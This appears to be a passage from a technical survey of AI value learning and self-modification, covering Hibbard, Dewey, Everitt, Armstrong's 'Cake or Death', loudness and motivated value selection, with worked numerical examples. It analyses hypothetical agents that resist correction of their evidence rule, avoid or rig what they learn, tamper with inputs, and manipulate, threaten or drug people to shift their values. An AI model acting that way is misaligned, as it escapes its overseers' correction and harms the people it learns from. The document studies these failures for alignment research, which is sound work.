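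Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit from their inner-state functions, but Everitt and Hutter thought a similar argument applied to both. Their warning fits his simpler environment well. If "the environment variable that is observed" had referred to $o$ instead of $s$, the agent would have used the box. An agent that learns its utility function is more exposed to this problem, because $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is consistent with every reward the agent sees, whether or not the agent is deluded. Rewards can never rule out $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$, so the designer has to rely on giving it a low starting probability.

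### Whether the agent would change its utility function

A utility function that discourages delusion helps only as long as the agent keeps it. To find out whether it would, Hibbard modeled an agent that chooses both an action and the policy it will follow next, a policy being a rule that picks an action for every history. If policy $\pi$ responds to history $h$ with action $a'$ and next policy $\pi'$, its value is

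$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The same $u$ appears at every step, which builds Dewey's argument against rewriting $U$ into the formula.

Hibbard proved that the best such agent never switches policy. If switching were strictly better, the new policy would have to do better than the old one at some later history. But the old policy already takes the best available option at every history, so this is impossible. The proof assumes a constant discount, an environment that can't read or write the agent's program, and an agent that changes only for a strict improvement. It doesn't use a world model, so it applies equally to utility functions that reward delusion.

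Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the result depends on how the agent calculates value. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Serious play earns an average of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. After the replacement, the agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by the original utility function, or 1 in total.

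| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of keeping | Value of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later utility function | either policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its later policy | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the replacement. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realize it will play differently afterwards, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

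Hibbard's strict-improvement assumption settles ties in favor of no change, and Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement would therefore hold for ignorant agents too. Their own, stronger theorem shows that any change a realistic agent makes leaves it acting optimally by its original utility function, no matter how it breaks ties. The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions depend on the modifications. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A realistic agent whose utility is its reward will protect that utility function but may still rig the chess program to report wins.

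Many practical learning systems don't meet these conditions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), agents without a world model fail the requirement to judge future scenarios by their current utility function, and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, fails to predict how a modification would change later behavior. The argument can also fail when other agents are present. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a rational agent that changes its goal because others can see the change and will treat it better, as judged by its original goal.

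Small errors in choosing actions can also undo the guarantee. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

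With $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, this rises from 0.01 at the first step to the maximum of 10 by step 67. This happens because discounting makes a disaster 66 steps away equivalent to a loss of about 0.01 today, which an agent this imprecise may accept. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals do not deteriorate this way. These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imprecise agent would do so badly.

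Hibbard saw that his theorem might seem to stop an agent from improving its world model. He replied that an agent learns a model by looking back over its history, whereas the theorem concerns forward-looking choices. But an agent can foresee that learning will change its model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed utility function of these numbers would reverse the agent's preferences when the model changed. An agent that anticipates this may try to keep its old model. It could avoid the problem by updating the utility function to match the new model, or by planning as if its model would never change.

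### Taking the utility function from people

Later in 2012, Hibbard considered what the utility function should contain. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), held that spring with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, he called Muehlhauser too pessimistic about machines learning human values, since people are good at learning what others value. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) compared the task to translation, where programs that learn from large samples of real language had overtaken those built on linguists' rules. However, an AI would have to be powerful to learn values well, and it would be unsafe until it had learned them.

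To avoid this, Hibbard used two agents. The first only observes the world and reports a model of it, including a model of each person. Many separate "surrogate" agents, which Hibbard assumed to be safe and of human-level ability, talk to people and act in its place. The second agent uses the finished model to act. To score a possible future, it shows that future to each modeled person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then applies a function $f$ to each rating, which gives more weight to improvements for people who are badly off, and averages the results. With $f(x) = 3x - x^2$, for example, raising a rating from 0.2 to 0.3 increases $f(x)$ by 0.25, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 0.13.

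If the agent rated a possible future by asking people as they would be in that future, it could score well by making them easier to please. Hibbard therefore had models of present-day people rate the future. He also fixed the list of people at the start, so the agent would gain nothing by creating new people who were easily satisfied.

Hibbard admitted that he could not prove the design safe, and that a modeled person would be imagining a future rather than living in it. He still argued that the agent would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate such a future close to zero. This argument relies on the model correctly predicting people's answers, including answers about situations that nobody has faced. The paper won a Singularity Institute prize for AI safety. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that the paper had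 since been largely forgotten, and conceded that it should have cited work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior.

People's values change, so Hibbard wanted the second agent to relearn them periodically and redefine its utility function. He noted that the proofs about self-modification don't cover this, because the redefinition would be built into the agent rather than chosen by it. Yet the agent's formula for choosing actions assumes that it will keep maximizing its current utility function. In the 2016 paper's terms, it is an ignorant agent. It has no reason to resist the update, but it wrongly predicts what it will do afterwards. A realistic agent would predict this correctly, and Everitt and Filan's group warned that it would then have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

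## Holding many candidate utility functions at once

Hibbard's second agent relearned people's values from time to time, but it chose its actions as if it would never relearn them. Dewey had described a value learner without this fault a year earlier. It holds a pool of candidate utility functions, gives each a probability, and takes into account that later evidence will change those probabilities.

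### Two probability distributions

Let $h$ stand for a complete interaction history, from the agent's first cycle to its last. Dewey's value learner chooses

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_{U} U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h).$$

The outer sum runs over every history that could follow from the past and the action being considered. $P_1$ is the probability of each history and plays the same role as $P$ in the earlier formulas. It can start from AIXI's weighted list of programs and improve with experience, so the designer needs to know very little about the environment.

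$P_2(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in $h$. The designer writes this rule, rather than the agent learning it from experience, and so decides which functions are candidates and what counts as evidence for each. Dewey said an agent could learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function if people gave it an idea of what constitutes evidence about that function, which they do by specifying $P_2$.

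### A drone with a sandwich

*Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay on Dewey's formula, describes a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich without knowing whether the person is at home or at the office. Suppose the pool contains two utility functions. $U_{\text{home}}$ gives 1 for a delivery to the home and 0 for one to the office, and $U_{\text{office}}$ does the reverse. Both subtract 0.1 if the drone first sends a message to check. $P_2$ gives each function a probability of 0.5 without a reply, and gives the matching function a probability of 1 after one.

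If the drone flies straight to the home, it gets no evidence, and the history scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Flying straight to the office scores the same. If the drone checks, each reply has a probability of 0.5, and $P_1$ predicts that the drone will then fly to the address in the reply. Either way, the history ends with a delivery that the right function values at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the drone checks.

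A drone that judged this plan by its present 50-50 mixture would deliver without checking. Under that mixture, a delivery to either address is worth 0.5 whatever the reply, so checking only lowers the score to 0.4. As the essay points out, the drone in the example behaves sensibly because it scores each future with the probabilities it will have at the end of that future.

Checking is worthwhile only if the reply is accurate enough and the drone is unsure enough where the person is. If replies are right 80% of the time, checking scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If they are right less than 60% of the time, guessing scores higher. If the drone is 95% sure that the person is at home, flying straight there scores 0.95, while checking would score only 0.9 even if the reply were always right.

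Averaging over the pool can also lead to a compromise. Suppose the drone can't check, is 55% sure of the home, and could use a locker between the two addresses that scores 0.6 under both functions. It chooses the locker because the home averages 0.55, whereas a drone that acted only on the most likely function would deliver to the home. A commenter in *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading-group discussion, objected that averaging produces behavior that partly serves several goals and commits to none, and argued that children settle on the most likely goal when they work out what an adult is trying to do. But averaging favors a compromise only if it scores highly under the candidate functions. For example, leaving half a sandwich at each address would average 0 if it scored 0 under both functions.

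### The same agent with one utility function

The inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on the history, because the designer fixed the pool and $P_2$ in advance. It therefore defines a single function,

$$U^*(h) = \sum_{U} U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h).$$

With $U^*$ in place of the inner sum, the formula is exactly that of an observation-utility maximizer. For the drone, $U^*$ fits in a short table:

| History | Value by $U_{\text{home}}$ | Value by $U_{\text{office}}$ | Final probability of $U_{\text{home}}$ | $U^*$ |
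|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, flies home | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No check, flies to office | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply "home", flies home | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reply "home", flies to office | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Reply "office", flies to office | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reply "office", flies home | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

An observation-utility maximizer with the last column as its utility function would make the same choices as the value learner.

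The agent's final goal therefore stays the same while it learns, and Dewey's argument about rewriting $U$ also applies to $U^*$. The drone will welcome a reply, but it has a reason to resist a programmer who wants to correct $P_2$, because a drone with a different rule would score lower on the current $U^*$. It gains nothing by editing its stored probabilities, just as it gains nothing by falsifying its memories. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this is because updating in this formula is an abstract process, not a physical one.

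Describing the agent as learning is still useful, partly because the description is shorter. Suppose the evidence consists of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. A designer who wrote $U^*$ out as a table would need entries for all 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. With two candidates, and answers that are independent once the right candidate is known, the designer needs only one starting probability and 40 likelihoods, from which Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate after any set of answers.

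The description also explains why the agent investigates. *Moral uncertainty*, an online reference article, describes an agent with a "meta-utility function" that values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 otherwise. This agent has a motive to study political history, even though its meta-utility function never changes. The article adds that moral uncertainty works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. If the right address depended on the toss of a coin in a sealed box that somebody had since blown up, $P_2$ would stay at 0.5 for every history, and the drone would act exactly as if it were certain that the average of the two functions was correct.

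### Bostrom's sealed envelope

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an agent whose final goal is to realize whatever values are described on a sheet of paper in a sealed envelope. Before reading the paper, the agent can guess that someone is more likely to have written about reducing suffering than about covering lakes with plastic bags. It also has a reason to find out more, and to avoid irreversible actions that could prevent it from achieving a goal the paper may contain. Bostrom expected this caution to protect people only if the agent gave enough probability to values involving human welfare.

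His formula uses possible worlds $w$ instead of histories:

$$y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{w} P(w \mid E, y) \sum_{U} U(w)\,P(\mathcal{V}(U) \mid w).$$

Here $E$ is the agent's evidence, and $\mathcal{V}(U)$ is the statement that $U$ meets a value criterion, such as "the paper describes $U$". In Dewey's version, the designer must say what each history implies about the utility functions, whereas in Bostrom's the designer defines the criterion and the agent uses its general knowledge to work out which world it is in. If the drone's criterion is "$U$ rewards delivery to wherever the person is", then $U_{\text{home}}$ meets it with certainty in every world where the person is at home. Only the person's location remains uncertain, so a calendar entry or a light in the kitchen counts as evidence even if no one listed it.

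The criterion is hard to write. Bostrom noted that it must refer to the paper as it was at a particular time, because otherwise the agent might replace the text with an easier goal. Understanding people is also not enough, because an agent could know exactly what the writer meant and still pursue a different interpretation if its criterion specified that one.

### Writing the rule of evidence

Dewey's proposal requires the designer to specify $P_2$ instead of a utility function, but his paper says little about how to do this. Potapov and Rodionov (2013) objected in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* that he had presented only a general framework, without technical details of how to achieve safety.

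A designer can get $P_2$ wrong by leaving the right utility function out of the pool. If the person with no sandwich is at the gym, neither of the drone's functions is correct, and no evidence can lead it to the right one, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool that contains an adequate function. AIXI avoids the corresponding problem with environments by considering every program. A designer could likewise include every computable utility function, but would then need a $P_2$ that assigns sensible probabilities to infinitely many candidates.

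An agent can also misjudge how people's behavior relates to their values. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* calls this relation a "bridging law". It considers a law that assumes people have a noisy impression of their true values and choose rationally, apart from some noise. The essay says that both assumptions are false, and that an agent relying on this law will end up with a bad outcome from almost any starting probabilities.

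A false law about how people choose can outweigh a good starting point. Suppose the drone assumes that people choose the lunch they value more nine times out of ten. It starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a certain person values a sandwich more than a bag of chips, which is true. But the person is busy, and over ten days takes the chips eight times and the sandwich twice. Each choice of chips multiplies the odds in favor of chips by 9, and each choice of the sandwich divides them by 9, so the odds grow by a factor of $9^6$ = 531,441. The drone now favors chips by about 531 to 1, and more days like these will make it more certain. A more accurate law would account for people's biases and their imperfect impression of what they value, but the drone could not calculate with it until someone specified the biases.

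Several people have suggested criteria that would leave more of this work to the machine. *Superintelligence 21* lists three:

- Yudkowsky's proposal is for the agent to pursue whatever property its programmers are trying to describe when they talk about "friendliness".
- Bostrom's "Hail Mary" is for it to pursue whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values.
- The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using the values that a simulation of a particular person would report after a very large amount of computing time.

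Participants in the discussion also disagreed about what such a criterion achieves. The organizer wrote that a value learner would treat the word "friendly" as a clue to something hidden, so tricking its owner into saying the word would only make the clue less reliable. A commenter replied that a machine trained on such labels cannot distinguish them from the truth, and that forcing the owner to say "friendly" fits the training examples. The organizer answered that the agent's model includes a separate thing that the word is about. The organizer is right about agents that use Dewey's formula, because the designer puts that separate thing into $P_2$, but the commenter is right about systems that only learn to predict labels, which may contain no such thing. Dewey also claimed that, with a well-behaved $P_2$, an agent could not deliberately raise the probability that a particular utility function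 is the right one.

### Utility functions have no common scale

Even with a perfect $P_2$, the agent has to add up numbers from different utility functions. This is a problem because multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents, among both outcomes and gambles, unchanged. In *Loudness*, a short note from a workshop at MIRI, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) pointed out that this rescaling can still change what an uncertain agent does.

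Suppose the drone is 90% sure of $U_{\text{home}}$ and 10% sure of $U_{\text{office}}$, and can't check which is correct. Flying home scores 0.9 and flying to the office scores 0.1, so it flies home. Multiplying $U_{\text{office}}$ by any factor above 9 reverses the choice, even though the function still represents the same preferences. With a factor of ten, for example, flying to the office scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the drone goes there.

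The scale also affects how strongly the drone favors learning. If it can check, then checking and flying straight home both score 0.9 under the original functions. After the multiplication, a checked delivery is worth 0.9 under $U_{\text{home}}$ and 9 under $U_{\text{office}}$, so checking scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.71. The best guess without checking scores 1, so the drone now prefers to check.

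Fallenstein and Stiennon showed that an agent's choices depend on the starting probability and scale of each function only through a single number, which they called its loudness. Let $s(U)$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that $U$ gives to any outcome. If every function is first stretched or shrunk to run from 0 to 1, the loudness of $U$ is

$$L(U) = \frac{P(U)\,s(U)}{\sum_{U'} P(U')\,s(U')}.$$

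With the original functions and no checking, the loudnesses are 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying $U_{\text{office}}$ by ten changes them to 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 and 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53. Each pair adds up to 1, as probabilities would, but loudnesses don't measure how likely each function is to be correct.

More evidence about a person's preferences may not show how to scale the candidate utility functions. Fallenstein and Stiennon considered an agent learning the preferences of another agent that maximizes expected utility. $U$ and $10U$ predict the same choices, so observing those choices can't show which scale is right. They saw no standard grounds for saying that the observed agent's preferences are twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another, so the designer has to pick a scale.

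Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with rival moral theories. William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis on normative uncertainty, which Fallenstein and Stiennon cite, argues for giving theories equal variance when nothing else makes them comparable. Variance measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. The journal article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the same rule as the most plausible way of giving every theory "equal say".

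Giving every candidate utility function the same variance can lead to a different choice from giving every function the same range. Suppose a drone must choose one of ten addresses. It has 40% credence in a function that gives 1 to a single address and 0 to the rest, and 60% credence in a function that gives 1 to each of five other addresses and 0 to the rest. Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so with equal ranges the single address scores 0.4 and each of the five scores 0.6. To equalize the variances, the drone divides each function by its standard deviation, which is 0.3 for the first function and 0.5 for the second. The single address now scores 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 and each of the five scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the drone chooses the single address.

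MacAskill did not think equal variance was the truth about how theories compare. Suppose someone is unsure whether only human welfare matters or the welfare of all sentient creatures. It seems natural to give human welfare the same value on both theories, but a rule that equalizes their totals or spreads will usually give it different values. Gustafsson also objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that variance normalization sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent thinks might be true.

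### When it pays to refine one's values

An agent can sometimes avoid comparing scales by examining its options more closely. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, studied agents that start with a coarse description of an action and then distinguish several ways of carrying it out. Suppose option A scores 7 for honesty and 3 for kindness, while option B scores 4 and 6. The choice depends on how the agent weighs honesty against kindness. On reflection, the agent sees two equally likely versions of A, one scoring 8 and 7 and the other 6 and −1. The first version beats B on both values, so the agent can choose it without setting weights. London and Mohseni proved that finding such an option has a positive probability if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, but they did not claim that one always exists.

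Their main theorem concerns an agent with a single scale. Suppose it values an action at 5 because the action could turn out in two equally likely ways, worth 7 and 3. If the agent can tell the two apart and choose between them, it gets 7. The theorem states that free refinement of one of the best available actions always has a strictly positive expected value under two conditions:

- The agent's present valuation must equal the valuation it expects to have after reflection.
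- It must be genuinely uncertain how the refined options will compare, with no chance of an exact tie.

London and Mohseni built on a 1967 proof by I. J. Good, whose essay on the intelligence explosion had motivated Dewey. Good showed that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility. If each round of refinement reduces utility by a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is less than that amount. With expected gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a loss of 0.4 per round, it should stop after three rounds, for a net expected gain of 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3.

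Dewey's agent starts with its whole pool of utility functions and learns which is correct. London and Mohseni's agent instead discovers distinctions it had not considered, and part of its gain comes from having more options. The theorem also assumes that the agent is right to trust its own reflection. If reflection tends to corrupt its values, the agent may still expect a gain and be mistaken.

### Looking only part of the way ahead

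Dewey's agent evaluates every history to the end of its life, which no real machine could do. A real machine could look ahead a fixed number of steps instead, but this can remove its incentive to learn. If the reply to the drone's message will arrive just after the last step the drone considers, every future in which it checks includes the 0.1 penalty but not the answer. Checking then scores 0.4, which is less than guessing scores, so the drone guesses.

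*Value learners & wireheading* describes a more troubling effect. An agent that looks $N$ steps ahead has a reason to modify itself so that it looks only $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, then $N-2$, and so on. It cares about a fixed stretch of the future, and its later selves would otherwise care about a different one. In the comments, the essay's author compares this to a hedonist who plans only three years ahead and takes out a loan due after that.

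Suppose the loan pays for pleasures worth 5 in each of the first three years, and defaulting in the fourth year is worth −20. In the first year, the hedonist doesn't count the default, so the loan looks worth 15. But in the second year the hedonist will look ahead to the fourth and start saving to avoid the default, which reduces the pleasures of the second and third years to 2 each. This lowers the total the hedonist expects in the first year from 15 to 9, so the hedonist would like to prevent the saving. Over all four years, saving gives a total of 9, while preventing it gives −5.

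Go programs use this kind of shortcut when they look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. The essay suggests that a sufficiently self-aware program might make a worse move to limit what its later self can do. An agent that takes the action with the best immediate score avoids this conflict, but it does no planning, so all of its intelligence has to be in the scoring rule. According to the essay, value learners have good properties in theory but, frustratingly, "do not play well with approximation".

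Looking ahead forever can also leave an agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 proof that an optimal policy exists requires a continuous utility function, meaning roughly that events in the distant future can make only a very small difference. In their example of what can happen without continuity, an agent gets 1 − 1/$t$ for acting at step $t$, and nothing if it never acts. Acting at step 10 brings 0.9 and acting at step 100 brings 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better and no policy is best. A value learner could be in the same position if it lived forever, lost nothing by waiting and became a little surer of its goal at every step, because it would always do better to learn for one more step before acting. The proof does cover value learners whose combined function $U^*$ is continuous.

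Wyeth and Hutter also found that a general utility function must assign a value to histories that break off. Some of AIXI's programs produce a few observations and then stop, and one can interpret the missing probability either as the agent's death or as ignorance of what comes next. In one example, a safe action earns 1 at every step. A risky action earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, so the safe policy is worth 1. If a break means death, with no further reward, the risky policy is worth 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe action. If a break means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, it still expects a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter knew of no strong argument that the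 missing probability usually corresponds to death. The designer of a value learner has to decide how to value these histories for every function in the pool.

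## Why a value learner may steer what it learns

A value learner has to act before it has finished learning. Everything it does, including which questions it asks and whom, depends on the utility functions it currently considers likely. The agent may therefore steer what it learns about its values so that they become easier to satisfy, a danger Armstrong called motivated value selection. Dewey had claimed that a well-behaved value learner could not do this.

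An agent that learns from people's answers can influence those answers in many ways. Armstrong's list includes choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, and using leading or ambiguous questions. The agent could also choose its examples. People tend to judge pulling a lever so that a train kills one person differently from pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalizes from a few cases could therefore present whichever one gets the answer it wants. In extreme cases, it could threaten people or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. *Proper value learning through indifference*, an essay that Armstrong posted online in 2014, adds that the agent could change the order in which it processes its evidence, which programmers would find hard to detect.

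### Cake or Death

Armstrong's main example first appeared in his 2012 post *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that gives 1 for each cake and one that gives 1 for each death. It can produce either one cake or three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which function is correct. Asking loses no utility, and the answer will settle the question.

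If the agent doesn't ask, one cake scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people. If it asks, it will bake the cake or kill the three people, depending on the answer, and it considers both answers equally likely. The score for asking depends on which values the agent uses to judge what it will do afterwards.

Suppose the agent scores its options by its present 50-50 values. The cake is then worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Not asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong called this the naive Cake or Death problem. If the agent instead uses the values it will hold once it has the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3. Asking then scores (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks. Dewey's formula scores futures this way, which is why the sandwich drone would send a message.

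Armstrong warned that designers can easily make the naive mistake without noticing. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct utility function. The correct formula uses $P(C(u) \mid w)$, the probability of $C(u)$ in a particular world $w$, where the programmer has given a specific answer. The faulty formula uses $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the probability given only the agent's present evidence $e$ and its next action $a$. It gives cake a probability of 0.5 even in a world where the programmer has just said "cake".

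### An agent that can predict the answer

Using later values creates a different problem when the agent can foresee them. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and killing three people scores 1.5. The agent therefore avoids the question and kills three people.

The same agent would be eager to ask if cakes were easier to produce than deaths. If it could produce either three cakes or one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up to 1.5 to get the answer. Armstrong noted that such sacrifices could include very painful effects on people.

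The fault is in the rule of evidence, which counts hearing an answer but ignores knowing what the answer would be. A commenter on the 2012 post traced this to how Armstrong defined a "world". His worlds contain only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. A world could instead specify what the programmer would say if asked. An agent that predicts the answer "cake" would then know that it is in a cake world whether or not it asks. In that world, three deaths would score 0 and one cake would score 1, so the agent would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

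### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong turned this into a general requirement, which he called conservation of expected ethics:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every utility function } u \text{ and action } a.$$

The left side is the average of the probabilities that the agent may assign to $C(u)$ after taking action $a$. The action may change the probability of $C(u)$ a great deal, but the agent must not be able to predict the direction of the change.

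Ordinary beliefs already work like this under Bayes' rule. When the greenhouse controller opened its vent as a test, it started with a probability of 0.5 that the air outside was cool. A fall in temperature, which had a probability of 0.6, would raise this to 0.75, and no fall would lower it to 0.125. The expected probability after the test is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, so choosing to run the test can't, on average, make the controller more confident that the air is cool.

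The cake agent meets Armstrong's condition as long as it can't predict the answer, because asking is then equally likely to move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or to 1. Once the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is certain to set the probability to 1, so the agent meets the condition only if the probability is already 1. An agent that satisfies the condition therefore adopts the programmer's answer as soon as it can predict it.

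The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had called roughly the same condition "Weak Desire Reflection" in a 2008 article. Ryan Carey pointed to the article in a comment on a later post by Armstrong. London and Mohseni make a related assumption in their theorem on refining values.

The condition is too weak, however, because some statements combine facts with values. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard option. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, but will find out before it acts. Its values are split 50-50 between cakes and deaths, so it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. After hearing this, it would make one of the hard option, for a score of 1, so it prefers not to hear it.

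The simple condition doesn't detect this. Cake and death are interchangeable in the example, so the agent's probability for each is 0.5 whether or not it listens. But listening changes the link between the values and the facts. If cakes turn out to be easy, an agent that has listened gives cake a probability of 0, while an agent that has avoided the message still gives it 0.5.

Armstrong's stronger condition applies the same requirement under every fact $h$:

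$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h) \quad \text{for every } u,\ a \text{ and } h.$$

Let $h$ be "cakes are easy". The agent knows that, given $h$, listening would lead it to assign cake a probability of 0, so it must already assign cake that probability given $h$. It will make one of the hard option and score 1 whether or not it listens.

The stronger condition also excludes some ways of learning from manipulated answers. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagined an agent that could build either of two robots. One rewires people at random to give one answer or the other. The second finds out what people are about to say and rewires them to say the opposite. If the agent starts with a 50% probability on each of two possible values, both robots satisfy the simple condition, because each answer remains equally likely. But let $h$ be the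 fact that a certain person, left alone, would have said "cake". Given $h$, an ordinary question takes the probability of cake to 1, random rewiring leaves it at 0.5 on average, and reversing the answer takes it to 0. The stronger condition requires all three to be equal, so it rules out any rule of evidence that treats the rewired answers like ordinary ones.

An agent that meets the stronger condition and judges future actions by its future values has no reason to avoid learning about its values, but it doesn't seek that knowledge for its own sake. It will ask about its values if the answer could improve its decisions. An agent that could not affect the world would be indifferent to changes in its values. A designer might want a young agent to be more curious than this, but an added reward for learning would bring back some reluctance to learn. For example, the agent might avoid a person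 who was likely to contradict what others had taught it. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfied the condition, and he was unsure whether requiring it for every fact was too strict to be useful.

### Dewey's footnote

In a footnote to his 2011 paper, Dewey argued that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory can't deliberately change how likely it thinks a utility function is to be correct. Armstrong's examples seem to contradict this, and the algebra shows what the footnote leaves out.

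Suppose the agent follows a plan $\pi$. Dewey's $P_1$ gives the probability of each history $h$ under that plan, and $P_2$ gives the probability of a utility function $U$ after that history. The average probability that the agent will end up assigning to $U$ is

$$\sum_h P_1(h \mid \pi)\,P_2(U \mid h).$$

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ both come from a single joint distribution over utility functions and histories, each product in this sum equals $P(U, h \mid \pi)$, the probability that $U$ is correct and $h$ occurs. Adding these up gives

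$$\sum_h P(U, h \mid \pi) = P(U \mid \pi).$$

The axioms guarantee this, but Dewey's conclusion also requires $P(U \mid \pi) = P(U)$, which means that the correct utility function doesn't depend on what the agent does. The cake agent that can predict its programmer violates this assumption without violating any axiom. It gives cake a probability of 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, and both are valid probabilities.

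The footnote can also fail because $P_1$ and $P_2$ don't fit together. Armstrong (2016) started a long argument about this possibility by claiming, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, that agents which infer people's goals from their behavior would have a motive to manipulate that behavior. Christiano and Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments.

In an example from Taylor, a machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving the person heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and withholding it is worth 0. Afterwards the person will say whether they like it, and the machine assumes an 80% chance that the answer will be true. Giving heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so the machine withholds it. It expects to learn the same amount either way, and it has no reason to think that the drug will change what the person says.

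Suppose, however, that the machine makes its predictions with a separate model, which correctly says that anyone given heroin will say they like it. It still interprets the statement with the old rule. When the person says "I like it", the probability that they do rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73.$$

Giving heroin now scores 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 ≈ 2.3, so the machine administers the drug. It can calculate in advance that its probability will rise from 0.4 to 0.73, whatever the person is really like. With a single model, it would have assigned a probability of 0.44 to the answer "I like it" and 0.56 to the opposite answer. Weighted by those chances, the resulting probabilities of 0.73 and 0.14 average to 0.4.

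Taylor wrote a formula with two models as a guess at what Armstrong had in mind, and said that nobody had proposed building an agent that way. Armstrong replied that he instead meant a machine that assumes people always choose what is best for them. If such a machine predicts that people will take more heroin after someone forces it on them, it can conclude that they like heroin in exactly those circumstances.

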